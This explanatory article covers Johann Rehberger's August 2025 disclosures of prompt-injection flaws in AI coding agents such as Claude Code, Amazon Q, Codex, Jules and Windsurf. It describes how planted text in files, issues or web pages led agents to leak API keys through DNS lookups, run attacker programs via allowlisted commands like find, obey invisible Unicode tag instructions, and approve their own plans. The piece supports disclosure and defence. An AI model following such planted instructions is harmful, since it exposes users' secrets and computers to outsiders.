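# The Month of AI Bugs: the August 2025 security disclosures against AI coding agents

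## What the campaign was and what it tested

The Month of AI Bugs was a series of 29 blog posts that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025 on his site, Embrace The Red. Most describe security flaws in coding agents. A coding agent, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and calls other tools to do programming work. Nearly all of the flaws depend on prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction.

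Rehberger works independently and also goes by the handle wunderwuzzi. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a conference talk that December, Rehberger (2025) said he had set up several offensive security teams, which attack computer systems with permission to find their weak points. He had wanted to run a month of AI bugs since 2023, when OpenAI let outside companies connect plugins to ChatGPT and many vulnerable ones appeared almost at once. By 2025 he thought the situation was similar and the risks were higher, because narrow plugins had grown into agents with many tools that could act without asking anyone.

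The series was advocacy as well as research. In his announcement, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he said its main purpose was to raise awareness. He also wanted developers and testers to recognise common mistakes before they released a product, and he hoped to counter marketing for systems that, in his view, nobody could yet build securely. On the campaign's website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he added that he aimed to expose vendors who did not respond to reports and so push them to act.

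### The older "month of bugs"

The name recalls a practice that goes back to July 2006, when HD Moore published one web browser flaw every day and called it the Month of Browser Bugs. Moore, who created Metasploit, a toolkit that automates attacks on known software flaws, told CIO he did it "to create awareness" (*After feud, researcher promises daily browser bugs*). He had found the flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed an application systematically altered data and record how it reacts. According to The Register's *Daily flaws ratchet up debate* (2006), he ran five of them and found hundreds of vulnerabilities. He first warned the browser makers that attackers could use the same tools, then went public because their response seemed slow to him. Microsoft objected, saying that reporting a flaw directly to the vendor served everyone's interests. Other researchers later used the same format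 for other software, including operating-system kernels.

In *A Month of Browser Bugs*, Bruce Schneier (2006) tallied Moore's results as 25 flaws in Internet Explorer, two each in Mozilla and Safari, and one each in Opera and Konqueror. He guessed that Moore could have gone on indefinitely, and concluded that coding standards were bad across the software industry. When a reader suggested that Internet Explorer's total might reflect how much attention researchers gave it, Schneier agreed that this was almost certainly true and said he would not use the figures to compare the browsers' security. Similarly, the long run of flaws that Rehberger found in his spare evenings is some evidence about the security of AI coding agents as a class, but it is a poor guide to which agent is worst.

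Rehberger kept closer than Moore to the procedure Microsoft had asked for. In this procedure, called coordinated or responsible disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes only after a fix, or after an agreed or customary delay, often 90 days. Rehberger said he had reported the flaws to the vendors first, and his posts include notes on how the reporting went. Some flaws also received a CVE, a public catalogue number for a specific software vulnerability, which lets users and administrators check whether their version is affected. One example is CVE-2025-55284, a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

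### How a coding agent works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the login test fails and fix it. The agent's software sends the model this request along with a system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions and usually describes the tools the model may call. The model replies by proposing an action, in this case reading the test file. The software reads the file and adds its contents to the text the model receives next. The model then proposes an edit to the code, followed by a command to rerun the test. The cycle continues until the test passes or the model gives up.

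Most of the campaign concerns the rule that decides whether the software runs an agent's proposed action at once or stops to ask the user. According to Embrace the Red's *Claude Code*, Claude Code normally asked before running a command but never before reading a file in the project. This question is called an approval prompt. Vendors also use the phrase "human in the loop". AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division that answers some of Rehberger's posts, uses "Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) confirmation". AWS's *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) uses "tool authorization prompt" for the same step in its Kiro command-line agent.

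Auto-approval means an action runs without an approval prompt, either by default or because a setting allows it. Most products auto-approve some actions, because an agent that stopped at every harmless step would be tedious to use. They usually do this with an allowlist, a list of commands, folders or internet domains that the agent may use without asking. Claude Code's list included `whoami`, a command that prints the name of the current user.

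Agents commonly store these permissions in a settings file, which sits in the project folder or in the user's own profile. The file also lists the agent's extra tools, many of which come from MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that provides tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The agent's software may start such a program itself, so a change to a settings file can cause a new program to run on the computer.

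A successful prompt injection usually causes one of two kinds of harm. The first is exfiltration, which sends private data to someone who should not have it. The data is typically an API key, a password-like string that a program uses to log in to an online service. Developers often keep these keys in a plain file beside their code. The second is remote code execution, which is worse because an outsider can run programs of their choice on the victim's machine and do most of what the victim can do there.

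### On the developer's computer or on the vendor's

Rehberger's slides divide coding agents by where they run. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Amazon Q Developer, AWS Kiro and Amp run on the developer's own computer, several of them inside a code editor. Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* explains that Windsurf is itself an editor, built from a copy of Microsoft's VS Code, and its agent is called Cascade. The slides list Devin, OpenHands, Google's Jules and the web version of OpenAI's Codex as cloud agents, which work on a remote machine.

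The difference changes what an attacker can reach. A local agent works among the developer's own files, saved credentials and network connections, and the approval prompt is often the main thing protecting them from a bad instruction. A cloud agent works on a copy of the project. The user typically hands over a task and comes back later, so nobody is there to answer questions, and protection has to come from the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, secrets and networks the agent can reach.

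OpenHands also has a version that people run on their own machines, and Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* urges them to follow the project's advice and run it in a sandbox. An attack then stays inside the container, but any code, data or keys the user has put there remain exposed, so Rehberger also recommended firewall settings that restrict outgoing connections.

### How Rehberger looked for flaws

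He applied the same short routine to one product after another. He first got the agent to print its system prompt, which shows the tools the model can call. According to the slides, he then sorted the tools by whether the agent needed the developer's consent to use them and by how much harm they could do. When a tool could do serious harm and needed no consent, he built a demonstration that used planted text to try to make the agent misuse it.

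Rehberger followed this routine with Claude Code. Its system prompt listed tools for reading, searching and listing files, and one for running commands. Running commands was the dangerous part and normally needed approval, but during everyday use he noticed that `whoami` ran without any. He searched the program's code for that word, found the allowlist around it, and had Claude itself examine the list for commands that could send data out, which turned up several. He put his test text in a source-code file because that was the quickest to try, but noted that it could also arrive through a web search, an MCP server or a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

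Rehberger told his December audience that planted text written for one agent often worked unchanged on others. By the middle of 2025 he had a set of tests, which Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro* calls his "Month of AI Bugs security tests", and he ran some of them on Kiro the day Amazon released it. The testing was cheap by the standards of professional security work. The title of his first post on Devin gives the cost of testing that agent as $500.

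One working demonstration is enough to prove that planted text can lead an agent to take a harmful action. It does not show how likely the attack is to succeed against an ordinary user, whose model version, settings and habits may differ from the tester's. Rehberger was also searching for the weakest point, so his findings show the worst behaviour he could find in an agent, not how the agent usually behaves.

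### The 29 posts

The announcement promised more than 20 posts, one every weekday with an occasional extra at the weekend. August 2025 had 21 weekdays, and Rehberger exceeded that schedule. By the middle of the month, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had listed fifteen reports for fifteen consecutive days in *The Summer of Johann*. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists and numbers all the posts but doesn't date them. The table's dates from 16 August onward are therefore inferred, assuming that the daily posts continued and that each post's number matches its day of the month.

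In the table, a DNS request is the lookup a computer uses to turn a site's name into a network address. It can carry data out even when the agent opens no web page. Invisible instructions are written in characters that a screen does not display but a model still reads.

| August 2025 | Product | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Exfiltration of chat history and memories |
| 2 | ChatGPT Codex (OpenAI) | Remote control of the cloud machine through an overly broad domain allowlist |
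| 3 | Filesystem MCP server (Anthropic) | Access to folders outside the permitted ones |
| 4 | Cursor | Exfiltration through images in diagrams |
| 5 | Amp | Agent edits its own settings file; arbitrary commands follow |
| 6–8 | Devin | Commands without approval; several routes for exfiltration; local ports open to the internet |
| 9–10 | OpenHands | Exfiltration of access tokens; remote code execution |
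| 11 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Exfiltration through DNS requests |
| 12 | GitHub Copilot | Agent turns on auto-approval in a settings file; remote code execution follows |
| 13–15 | Jules (Google) | Exfiltration; remote control; invisible instructions |
| 16–17 | Amp | Invisible instructions; exfiltration through images |
| 18–20 | Amazon Q Developer | Exfiltration through DNS requests; remote code execution; invisible instructions |
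| 21–23 | Windsurf | Exfiltration of secrets; exfiltration that persists through stored memories; invisible instructions |
| 24 | Deep research agents | Exfiltration |
| 25 | Manus | Internal code-editing server open to the internet |
| 26 | AWS Kiro | Agent edits its own settings files; arbitrary commands follow |
| 27 | Cline | Exfiltration through images |
| 28 | Windsurf | Missing security controls on tools from MCP servers |
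| 29 | AgentHopper | Demonstration of an "AI virus" |

Windsurf had the most posts, with four. Amp, Devin, Jules and Amazon Q Developer had three each, OpenHands had two, and the remaining products had one each. Schneier's caution about counting browser flaws applies here, because four posts on Windsurf and one on Cursor reflect how Rehberger divided his time and material at least as much as they reflect the products. Some posts also cover more than one weakness. Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* chains several together, and the post on Kiro describes two separate ways in. Rehberger's later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), puts the total at "over two dozen previously unknown security vulnerabilities".

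Twelve of the products are coding agents. The others are ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, an MCP server, a group of research assistants that search the web and write reports, and Manus, a general-purpose agent with a programming environment. Several of the twelve had many users at the time. Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* notes that the product's VS Code extension had passed a million downloads, and Embrace the Red's *Cline* reports that Cline's website advertised more than two million.

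Unlike the earlier posts, the last one describes AgentHopper, a program Rehberger wrote to test whether an infection could spread from one developer's coding agent to another's through shared code. It relied only on flaws that the vendors had already patched, according to Embrace the Red's *AgentHopper*. It was a research demonstration, and he never released it against real users.

In the announcement, published before the first of these posts, Rehberger wrote that every coding agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities.

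## How planted text takes control of a coding agent

Rehberger breaks nearly all of these attacks into the same three steps, which he calls the "AI kill chain", after a military term for the stages of an attack. *AI Kill Chain in Action*, one of Embrace The Red's posts on Devin, lists them as prompt injection, confused deputy and automatic tool invocation.

In the earlier example, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing login test. Suppose a stranger has contributed a source file to the project and put a comment in it meant for the agent. The agent opens the file because the task requires it. The agent's software adds the whole file, including the comment, to the text that the model receives next, so the model has instructions from two people. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, it proposes a command that the stranger chose, and the software runs that command under the developer's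 account without the stranger needing a password or access to the computer.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person influencing it and ends up using that authority on that person's behalf. A coding agent fits this description. The developer has given it access to files, saved logins and the network, and the operating system cannot tell commands the developer wanted from commands an attacker wanted, because both come from the same program. Automatic tool invocation, or auto-approval, lets the attacker's command run before the developer can stop it.

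At least one flaw in the series does not depend on this chain. Embrace the Red attributes the vulnerability in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server to faulty checking of folder paths, an ordinary programming mistake. Rehberger also warned in the Devin post that a backdoor in the model could lead an agent to take a harmful action without any planted text, though he gave no example. But when Willison reviewed the first fifteen reports, he attributed the problems in every tool to "classic" prompt injection.

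### Why the model cannot keep data and instructions apart

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The agent's software adds markers to this sequence to show which text came from the vendor, the user or a tool such as the file reader. Training teaches the model to give some sources more weight than others, but nothing outside the model stops it from acting on instructions from the wrong source.

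Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a model has no such separation. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, an NCSC official says that for a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may therefore never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists the usual countermeasures, such as detecting attempts, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking the data for the model. The NCSC objects that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does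 not distinguish between the two".

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes of models' internal states to measure which role, such as user or tool, a model assigns to a passage. Style affected the assigned role more than the label did. A command on a web page that sounded like a user's request registered internally as one, even though the software had labelled it as tool output. Attacks on frontier models succeeded 60% of the time when the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning, and almost never otherwise. The degree of confusion, measured before the model wrote anything, also predicted whether an attack would work. According to Willison's summary of the paper in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, rewording the planted text so that it no longer resembled a trusted role cut average success from 61% to 10%. If these findings are right,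 labelling a file as data can help, but a well-written comment inside the file can outweigh the label.

The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". According to the news site The Record, the usual fixes for confused deputies do not carry over to language models. In an ordinary program, the programmer can attach the requester's identity to each request and check it before acting, but a model that has read text from two people cannot reliably tell whose request it is carrying out. In his first Embrace the Red post on Windsurf, Rehberger concluded that prompt injection has no deterministic fix (one that works every time), and that the software around the model has to enforce security after the model produces its output.

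### Where the text came from and what the user did

The demonstrations needed only ordinary requests from the user. Devin read the planted text on a web page it visited during its research. A user could cause this by asking Devin to look at some websites or investigate a GitHub issue (a ticket on the code-hosting site, typically reporting a bug). The request could be a single message in Slack, a workplace chat program, and Devin then worked unsupervised.

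With Google's Jules, the planted text was in the issue itself. People outside the team can usually open issues on a public project, so the attacker may need no special access. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a request that only asked Jules to check out the issue. Users had also recently become able to assign Jules an issue by adding a tag. When Rehberger tried this on the day he published, Jules copied the issue's text straight into its task.

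Planted text in a file could take control of Amazon Q Developer or Windsurf once the agent processed the file. Embrace the Red also lists websites and poisoned reference documents, which an agent retrieves for background, as ways to attack Windsurf. Tool results can also carry planted text. In these attacks, images mostly serve to carry data out.

Newer features have given attackers more places to plant text. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, from February 2026, covers skills, which are files of instructions that extend what an agent can do. The agent reads the full file only when it uses the skill, but the skill's name and description are in the system prompt from the start, so text planted there reaches the model before the skill is used.

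Some coding agents run with no user involved. The team behind the coding agent Cline had set up Claude Code to sort new issues on its GitHub project. The agent started whenever anyone opened an issue, and it had permission to run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take over this agent with text in an issue's title and then, through a chain of steps, reach the project's release process. By Willison's account, Cline was slow to deal with the report, and an anonymous attacker published an altered release of the product, which installed an extra program but did nothing worse.

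### Text that people cannot see

The invisible instructions in the posts on Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf are written in tag characters, which are part of Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in the world's writing systems. Tag characters include invisible counterparts of English letters, digits and punctuation. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that tags began as hidden markers of a text's language and now help to form a few flag emoji. The flag of England, for example, is a black flag followed by invisible letters that spell out the region. Software that does not recognise tags is supposed to show nothing in their place.

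In January 2024 Riley Goodside found that ChatGPT followed instructions written in these characters. In his demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a harmless-looking piece of pasted text caused ChatGPT to create an image. A model can read such text because it receives the character codes, not the text as displayed on screen. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, notes that the software that splits text into tokens keeps tag characters as distinct tokens, so they reach the model. AWS adds that models learn to interpret them from their large training data.

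Not every model can follow instructions written in invisible characters. According to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Windsurf's own SWE-1 model seemed able to detect the characters but not to follow them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, running in the same editor, followed instructions in a file that looked empty, though Windsurf's small preview pane displayed the text. Google's early models were poor at this, but Rehberger found that models from Gemini 2.5 onward often followed hidden instructions.

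Invisible text gives an attacker no new powers over the agent, and Rehberger rated it a less severe problem than tools that run without approval. But even a careful developer who reads an issue before handing it to the agent won't see the hidden instructions. Their effects may still be visible. For the demonstration issue, Jules listed the extra steps in a plan the user could read, but then approved its own plan without waiting.

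Rehberger also cautioned that hidden-text attacks were less reliable than visible ones. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that the latest Claude models sometimes refused to follow the hidden text, and the Jules post has a similar warning. Rehberger expected the attacks to become more reliable as models improved.

Graves's measurements support the caution. He gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions containing a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Without tools or any hint that hidden text was present, the models obeyed at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code but had no hint, they obeyed 0 to 11% of the time. The most susceptible combinations reached 98 to 100%, but only when the models could run code and their instructions described the encoding. Graves treats those high rates as a measure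 of what models can decode, since an attacker who controls only a web page could not normally add to the system prompt. He did not test Gemini, the model family behind Jules, which Rehberger had described as following hidden text "quite reliably".

### The repair, and who should make it

An application can fix this by deleting tag characters before the text reaches the model. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Amp's developers did this, as far as Rehberger could tell, and calls the fix simple and effective. Amazon Q Developer also handles the characters in the application. Many products also filter the model's output, which matters because a reply can contain hidden text. An application could instead make the characters visible on the screen, as Rehberger suggested to Windsurf.

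AWS points out that in Java programs, deleting tag characters in a single pass can leave fragments that join into a new one, so the filter has to repeat the pass until nothing changes. Deleting them also turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. The filter does not block the same instruction written in ordinary letters.

Model makers disagree about who is responsible for blocking hidden text. OpenAI removes tag characters before they reach its models, and in August 2025 Rehberger knew of no other company that did so. According to the slides in Embrace The Red's *HackSpaceCon New Important Instructions*, Anthropic did not treat the matter as a security risk when he reported it. He understood that it did not intend to change its models. Google accepted his report as a valid bug in 2024 but had not fixed it when he wrote about Jules. After another researcher demonstrated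 an attack on Gemini using hidden text, Google said it planned no fix. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that Google considered the problem social engineering, meaning the deception of a person, rather than a security vulnerability. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) dates the refusal to October.

Google's description suits a coding agent badly. A developer who assigns an issue to Jules is using it as intended, and the hidden text acts on the model. The better argument for leaving the filter to applications is that some Indian scripts and many emoji depend on other kinds of invisible character, as Graves notes, so a model maker that deleted them all would damage real text. But removing only tag characters would break just a few flag emoji, and a filter at the model maker would protect every application at once.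 Jules inherited the weakness from Google's own model. Graves considers filtering at the token stage the most robust defence, because the model then never receives the hidden text.

The makers still differed in early 2026 in how they handled invisible tags. Rehberger said in his December 2025 talk that Gemini 3 was still affected and that Google had made no change to the model or to its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. In February he found that Claude Code had begun to detect invisible tags and refuse them, though he could not tell whether Anthropic had done this on purpose. The claude.ai chat service had no such protection for skills. *Prompt Injection Defense*, an outside analysis of the source code of Claude Code version 2.1.88, found a filter that strips invisible characters from the tool lists and prompt templates that MCP servers supply. These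 measures protect users of Claude Code but not companies that build their own agents on Claude.

Across all conditions in Graves's tests, published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions in tag characters 43% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 55% of the time, against 0.1% for both OpenAI models. But one of those, GPT-5.2, followed instructions in a different invisible encoding 21% of the time, so removing tag characters does not block all hidden text.

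### When the model refuses

Models sometimes refused to follow the planted instructions. Devin refused Rehberger's first attempts, and the models behind Amp often refused direct requests to send out a secret. He succeeded in both cases after changing his approach. In his tests, Claude's refusals sometimes depended on incidental details of a request and had little to do with how harmful it was.

A permission rule should not rely on refusals of this kind, because the attacker is trying to influence the model that decides whether to refuse. An attacker can also try again with different wording, and one success may be enough. Rehberger advised Cognition, which makes Devin, not to rely on the model's behaviour, confirmations in the chat or instructions in the prompt when a tool can do serious harm. He recommended an approval step outside the conversation, where planted text cannot answer for the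 user.

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. In a public challenge that Willison described in June 2026, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to extract a secret, and none succeeded. Anthropic separately commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test newer Claude models in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions before they run. All 720 attempts failed, across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he noted that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where thousands of attempts had failed.

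People can also miss dangerous commands when asked to approve them. In another study that Anthropic published, 1,053 paid developers worked through a session in which one approval prompt had been replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands but let through about one in nine.

Later in August 2026, Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, and claimed it worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out, and Willison agreed, that the model never followed a planted instruction in this attack. The model did harm by running code in an environment the attacker had prepared, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped the attack. Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

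## Actions approved in advance because their names looked safe

A model may follow instructions planted in text it reads, so the software around it has to decide which actions need the user's permission. Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer based much of this decision on the command's name. If the developers had put that name on a list of safe commands, the command ran without an approval prompt. Other products use similar lists for the folders an agent may open or the internet domains it may contact.

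Agents do much of their work with standard programs that search files or show a project's history. The security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* that these programs are fast and well tested, and that using them saves the agent's developers from writing their own. An agent may search a project many times in one task, so vendors approve many such programs in advance.

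A command's name identifies the program, but what the program does also depends on its arguments (the words and options that follow the name) and sometimes on the computer it contacts. For example, a program that searches for files may have an option that deletes them. Planted text can influence the arguments the model writes, so an attacker only needs to find a permitted command with a harmful option.

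Trail of Bits found weaknesses of this kind in three popular agents, which it did not name because the vendors were still dealing with its reports. In each case, a single message made the agent run code of the testers' choosing without asking for approval. The testers typed their messages directly, but the firm says the same text works when someone plants it in a code comment or a project's files. The firm sees no easy fix within this design, because blocking all arguments would make the programs useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires complete knowledge of programs that can have hundreds of options.

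### Claude Code and the domain lookup

Rehberger found that Claude Code's built-in allowlist included `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, and `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`, which look up domain names. People use these four network programs to diagnose failed connections, and in ordinary use none of them changes or uploads files.

All four can cause a domain lookup, though, and a lookup sends text out of the machine. When a program needs to reach a site by name, the computer sends a query for the site's numeric address to a resolver, usually run by an internet provider or an employer. If the resolver has no stored answer, it forwards the query, including the full name, to the name server responsible for that domain.

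The owner of a domain controls every name beneath it, including names that nobody has set up. If an attacker owns example.com and the victim's computer looks up hello.example.com, the word "hello" reaches the attacker's name server, which can record it. The victim's computer never has to connect to the attacker's, because the resolver forwards the lookup. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar websites may therefore let the lookup through.

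Embrace the Red describes a demonstration in which text planted in a source file led Claude Code to read an API key from the project's secrets file. Claude Code then put the key at the front of a domain name that Rehberger controlled and ran `ping` on the result. The DNS lookup sent him the key even if no computer answered the ping. Rehberger also got the agent to send out environment variables, which are values that programs receive when they start and often include passwords.

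Many API keys fit into one lookup because they are only a few dozen letters and digits. A domain name can contain those characters, with up to 63 between two dots and about 250 in total. Copying out a large project this way would take many lookups, but an attacker who has a working key may not need the project's files.

Claude Code did not ask for approval before reading the file or running the lookup. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, because the agent has to read project files to work and looking up an ordinary site's name reveals very little. The harm came from putting the file's contents into the name being looked up, which a check that considers only which program is running cannot detect.

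Rehberger proposed removing the four programs from the allowlist so that each use would trigger an approval prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". This is consistent with the repair Rehberger proposed, but neither the entry nor his post describes the code change. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code gives more than a dozen examples of commands that run without a prompt, and none of the four is among them.

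The NVD entry also rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10, reflecting a serious loss of confidential data but no ability to alter the victim's files. Most installations received the fix automatically, and Anthropic later forced versions older than 1.0.24 to update.

### Amazon Q Developer's three categories

Amazon Q Developer trusted its file-reading tool by default but was supposed to ask before running commands. When Rehberger saw it run `ping` without asking, he searched the extension's code for `ping`, as he had searched Claude Code's for `whoami`. The developers had sorted commands into three categories: read-only, mutate (commands that change something) and destructive. The extension ran commands in the read-only category without asking.

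These categories describe what a command does to the developer's own machine. That makes sense for guarding against an agent that deletes files by mistake, but it leaves out what a command may reveal to others. `ping` and `dig` were correctly classed as read-only, yet both could send a secret out in a DNS lookup. Embrace the Red reports a demonstration in which Amazon Q sent the entire first line of a project's secrets file this way. Rehberger recorded the network traffic and found the key in it.

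The file-search program `find` was wrongly labeled safe. It lists files that match a description, such as every image changed in the past week. It can also delete those files or start another program to work on them, which lets it do whatever that program can do. Developers routinely use it for such jobs. Amazon Q would normally have asked before running most of those programs directly, but it did not ask when `find` started them.

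In the Embrace the Red demonstration, Rehberger planted text in a source file comment and asked Amazon Q to explain the file. The agent opened the computer's calculator, a standard, harmless way to show that an outsider can start programs. He then had it fetch further instructions from his web server and carry them out, and finally he connected the machine to a server for controlling computers remotely. An attacker can change the instructions on the web server at any time, so the planted text need not contain the harmful program. Unlike the lookup flaw, which exposed secrets, this one gave an outsider control of the computer, but AWS issued no CVE for it.

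Rehberger suggested to AWS that Amazon Q ask for approval either before every use of `find` or only when the arguments would start a program or delete files. He concluded from the code changes that Amazon had moved `find` to the mutate category, so that every use would require approval.

According to AWS, version 1.22.0 of the language server, the background program that does much of the plugin's work, began asking users before running `find`, `grep`, which searches for text inside files, and `echo`, which prints text. AWS does not explain why `echo` needed this, but a user can direct its output into a file. The server did not ask before running `ping` and `dig` until version 1.24.0, so users of 1.22.0 were protected from the `find` flaw but not from the leak through lookups.

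Rehberger easily found the dangerous entries by giving ChatGPT the read-only list and asking which commands could leak data, much as he had used Claude to examine Claude Code's list. ChatGPT picked out `ping` and `dig`. An attacker could do the same review, and the vendors could have done it before release.

### Folders and internet domains

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which lets a model read and edit files on a computer, had a similar error in how it handled folders. The user lists the permitted folders, and the server checks each request against that list. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, Rehberger read the public source code and found that the server checked only whether the requested path began with the text of a permitted path. If a user permitted a finance folder's "data" subfolder, the server also permitted "data-archived" beside it.

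Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate had reported the flaw before him. According to Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the server would list, read or write files in the neighbouring folder. After the server had allowed the access, Beber's team asked Claude about its permissions, and it replied that the access might be a "security vulnerability".

Beber also found a more serious error involving symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file somewhere else. In some cases the server checked the folder containing the link, not the file it pointed to. An attacker could use this to reach any file on the computer that the server's account could open. The attacker could also run programs by writing to a file that the system runs when the user logs in.

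Version 2025.7.1 fixed the check that compared only a path's opening characters, according to *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. Rehberger noticed that the fix was part of a rewrite of much of the server, which Anthropic had done to support another feature. Folder checks are much easier to repair than command checks, because a path has one structure, which the server can work out completely by following any links and then comparing whole folder names. A correct check also doesn't get in the user's way, since it refuses only requests outside the folders the user chose.

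The agent in the web version of OpenAI's Codex has no internet access by default. A user who turns access on can choose a ready-made list of allowed sites called "Common dependencies". According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, it covers sites developers commonly use to download software components. When OpenAI introduced internet access in June 2025, Willison thought the approach looked sensible because access was off by default and came with an allowlist.

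The list of permitted domains had 71 entries, and Rehberger noticed azure.com at once. Microsoft owns the domain, but its cloud customers can rent machines and choose names for them under it, so an attacker could rent a machine whose address the list already permitted. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes how Rehberger set up such a machine and planted text in a GitHub issue. When he asked Codex to investigate the issue, it downloaded and started a program that gave him control of the machine Codex was running on. He could then see the project's code and any secrets the user had stored in the environment.

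The flaw affected only users who had turned on internet access and chosen the ready-made list, and OpenAI's documentation warned them about prompt injection and code theft. But the list was meant to be safer than unrestricted access, and users would have had little reason to suspect an entry owned by Microsoft. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report without making a change. The entry also appears in a newer Chinese edition of the same documentation, *智能体互联网访问*.

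Removing azure.com would close this route, but the list also includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and publish files. A coding agent can hardly do without GitHub. Rehberger expected that other entries could be abused too, and he advised users to permit only the exact domains their project needs. According to OpenAI's documentation, finding the right domains may take trial and error. Users who follow this advice have to find them before the agent starts, and the task may fail if they miss one.

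### Shorter lists

The simplest fix is to take a program off the list, and how much this inconveniences users depends on the program. Few users of Claude Code would have noticed the extra prompts for the four network programs, because an agent working on code seldom needs to test a network connection. But coding agents search projects constantly, and after Amazon's fix each search needed approval unless the agent used a tool other than `find` or `grep`.

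Extra prompts also make each one less effective. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment in which most developers approved a clearly dangerous command is better evidence than the approval rate that people stop reading.

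Users also add to the list. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, it often offers not to ask again. If the user accepts, it saves the approval as a rule in a settings file, which is a separate danger if the agent can edit that file. Anthropic limits what these rules can cover. Even if a user has approved `find`, Claude Code still asks before using it to run a program, delete files or write to them.

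### Checking the arguments

Checking a command's arguments interrupts users less, because the software asks for approval only when a program is used in an unusual way. Claude Code now works this way. `find` and `grep` are on its built-in list of read-only commands, so ordinary searches run without a prompt. Rehberger had suggested this narrower fix for Amazon Q. It relies on the software interpreting a command exactly as the computer will.

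Claude Code's earlier check failed because its list of forbidden arguments was incomplete, as RyotaK (2026) showed in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*. Anthropic replaced the list in version 1.0.93 with a list of permitted arguments. The record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), attributes the flaw to errors in how Claude Code interpreted commands. It rates the severity at 8.7, higher than the lookup flaw, because an attacker could run any program. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in one of the agents it tested. The developers had blocked the well-known options for starting programs but left the arguments of two other tools unrestricted.

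A list of permitted arguments is safer because an option the developers overlooked makes the tool ask the user for approval. Claude Code now also asks when it cannot fully interpret a command, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Such checks still need maintenance. For example, Claude Code asks when the program that lists running processes might also print environment variables, and in version 2.1.290 Anthropic extended this check to another way of writing the option that prints them.

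Rules that users write have the same problem. Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile" because the same action can be written in many ways. A command written in an unexpected way usually causes only an unnecessary prompt if the rule grants permission, but it gets past a rule that forbids the action. For example, a rule against pushing code to a remote repository fails if the model adds an option in the middle of the command.

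An agent's software can also build the command itself and let the model supply only a search term. Trail of Bits calls this design a facade and found it safer than a list of approved command names. The firm still broke one such agent, because the software passed along a search term that looked like an option and the search program treated it as one. Most standard programs accept a marker meaning that everything after it is data, and placing the marker before the search term prevents this mistake.

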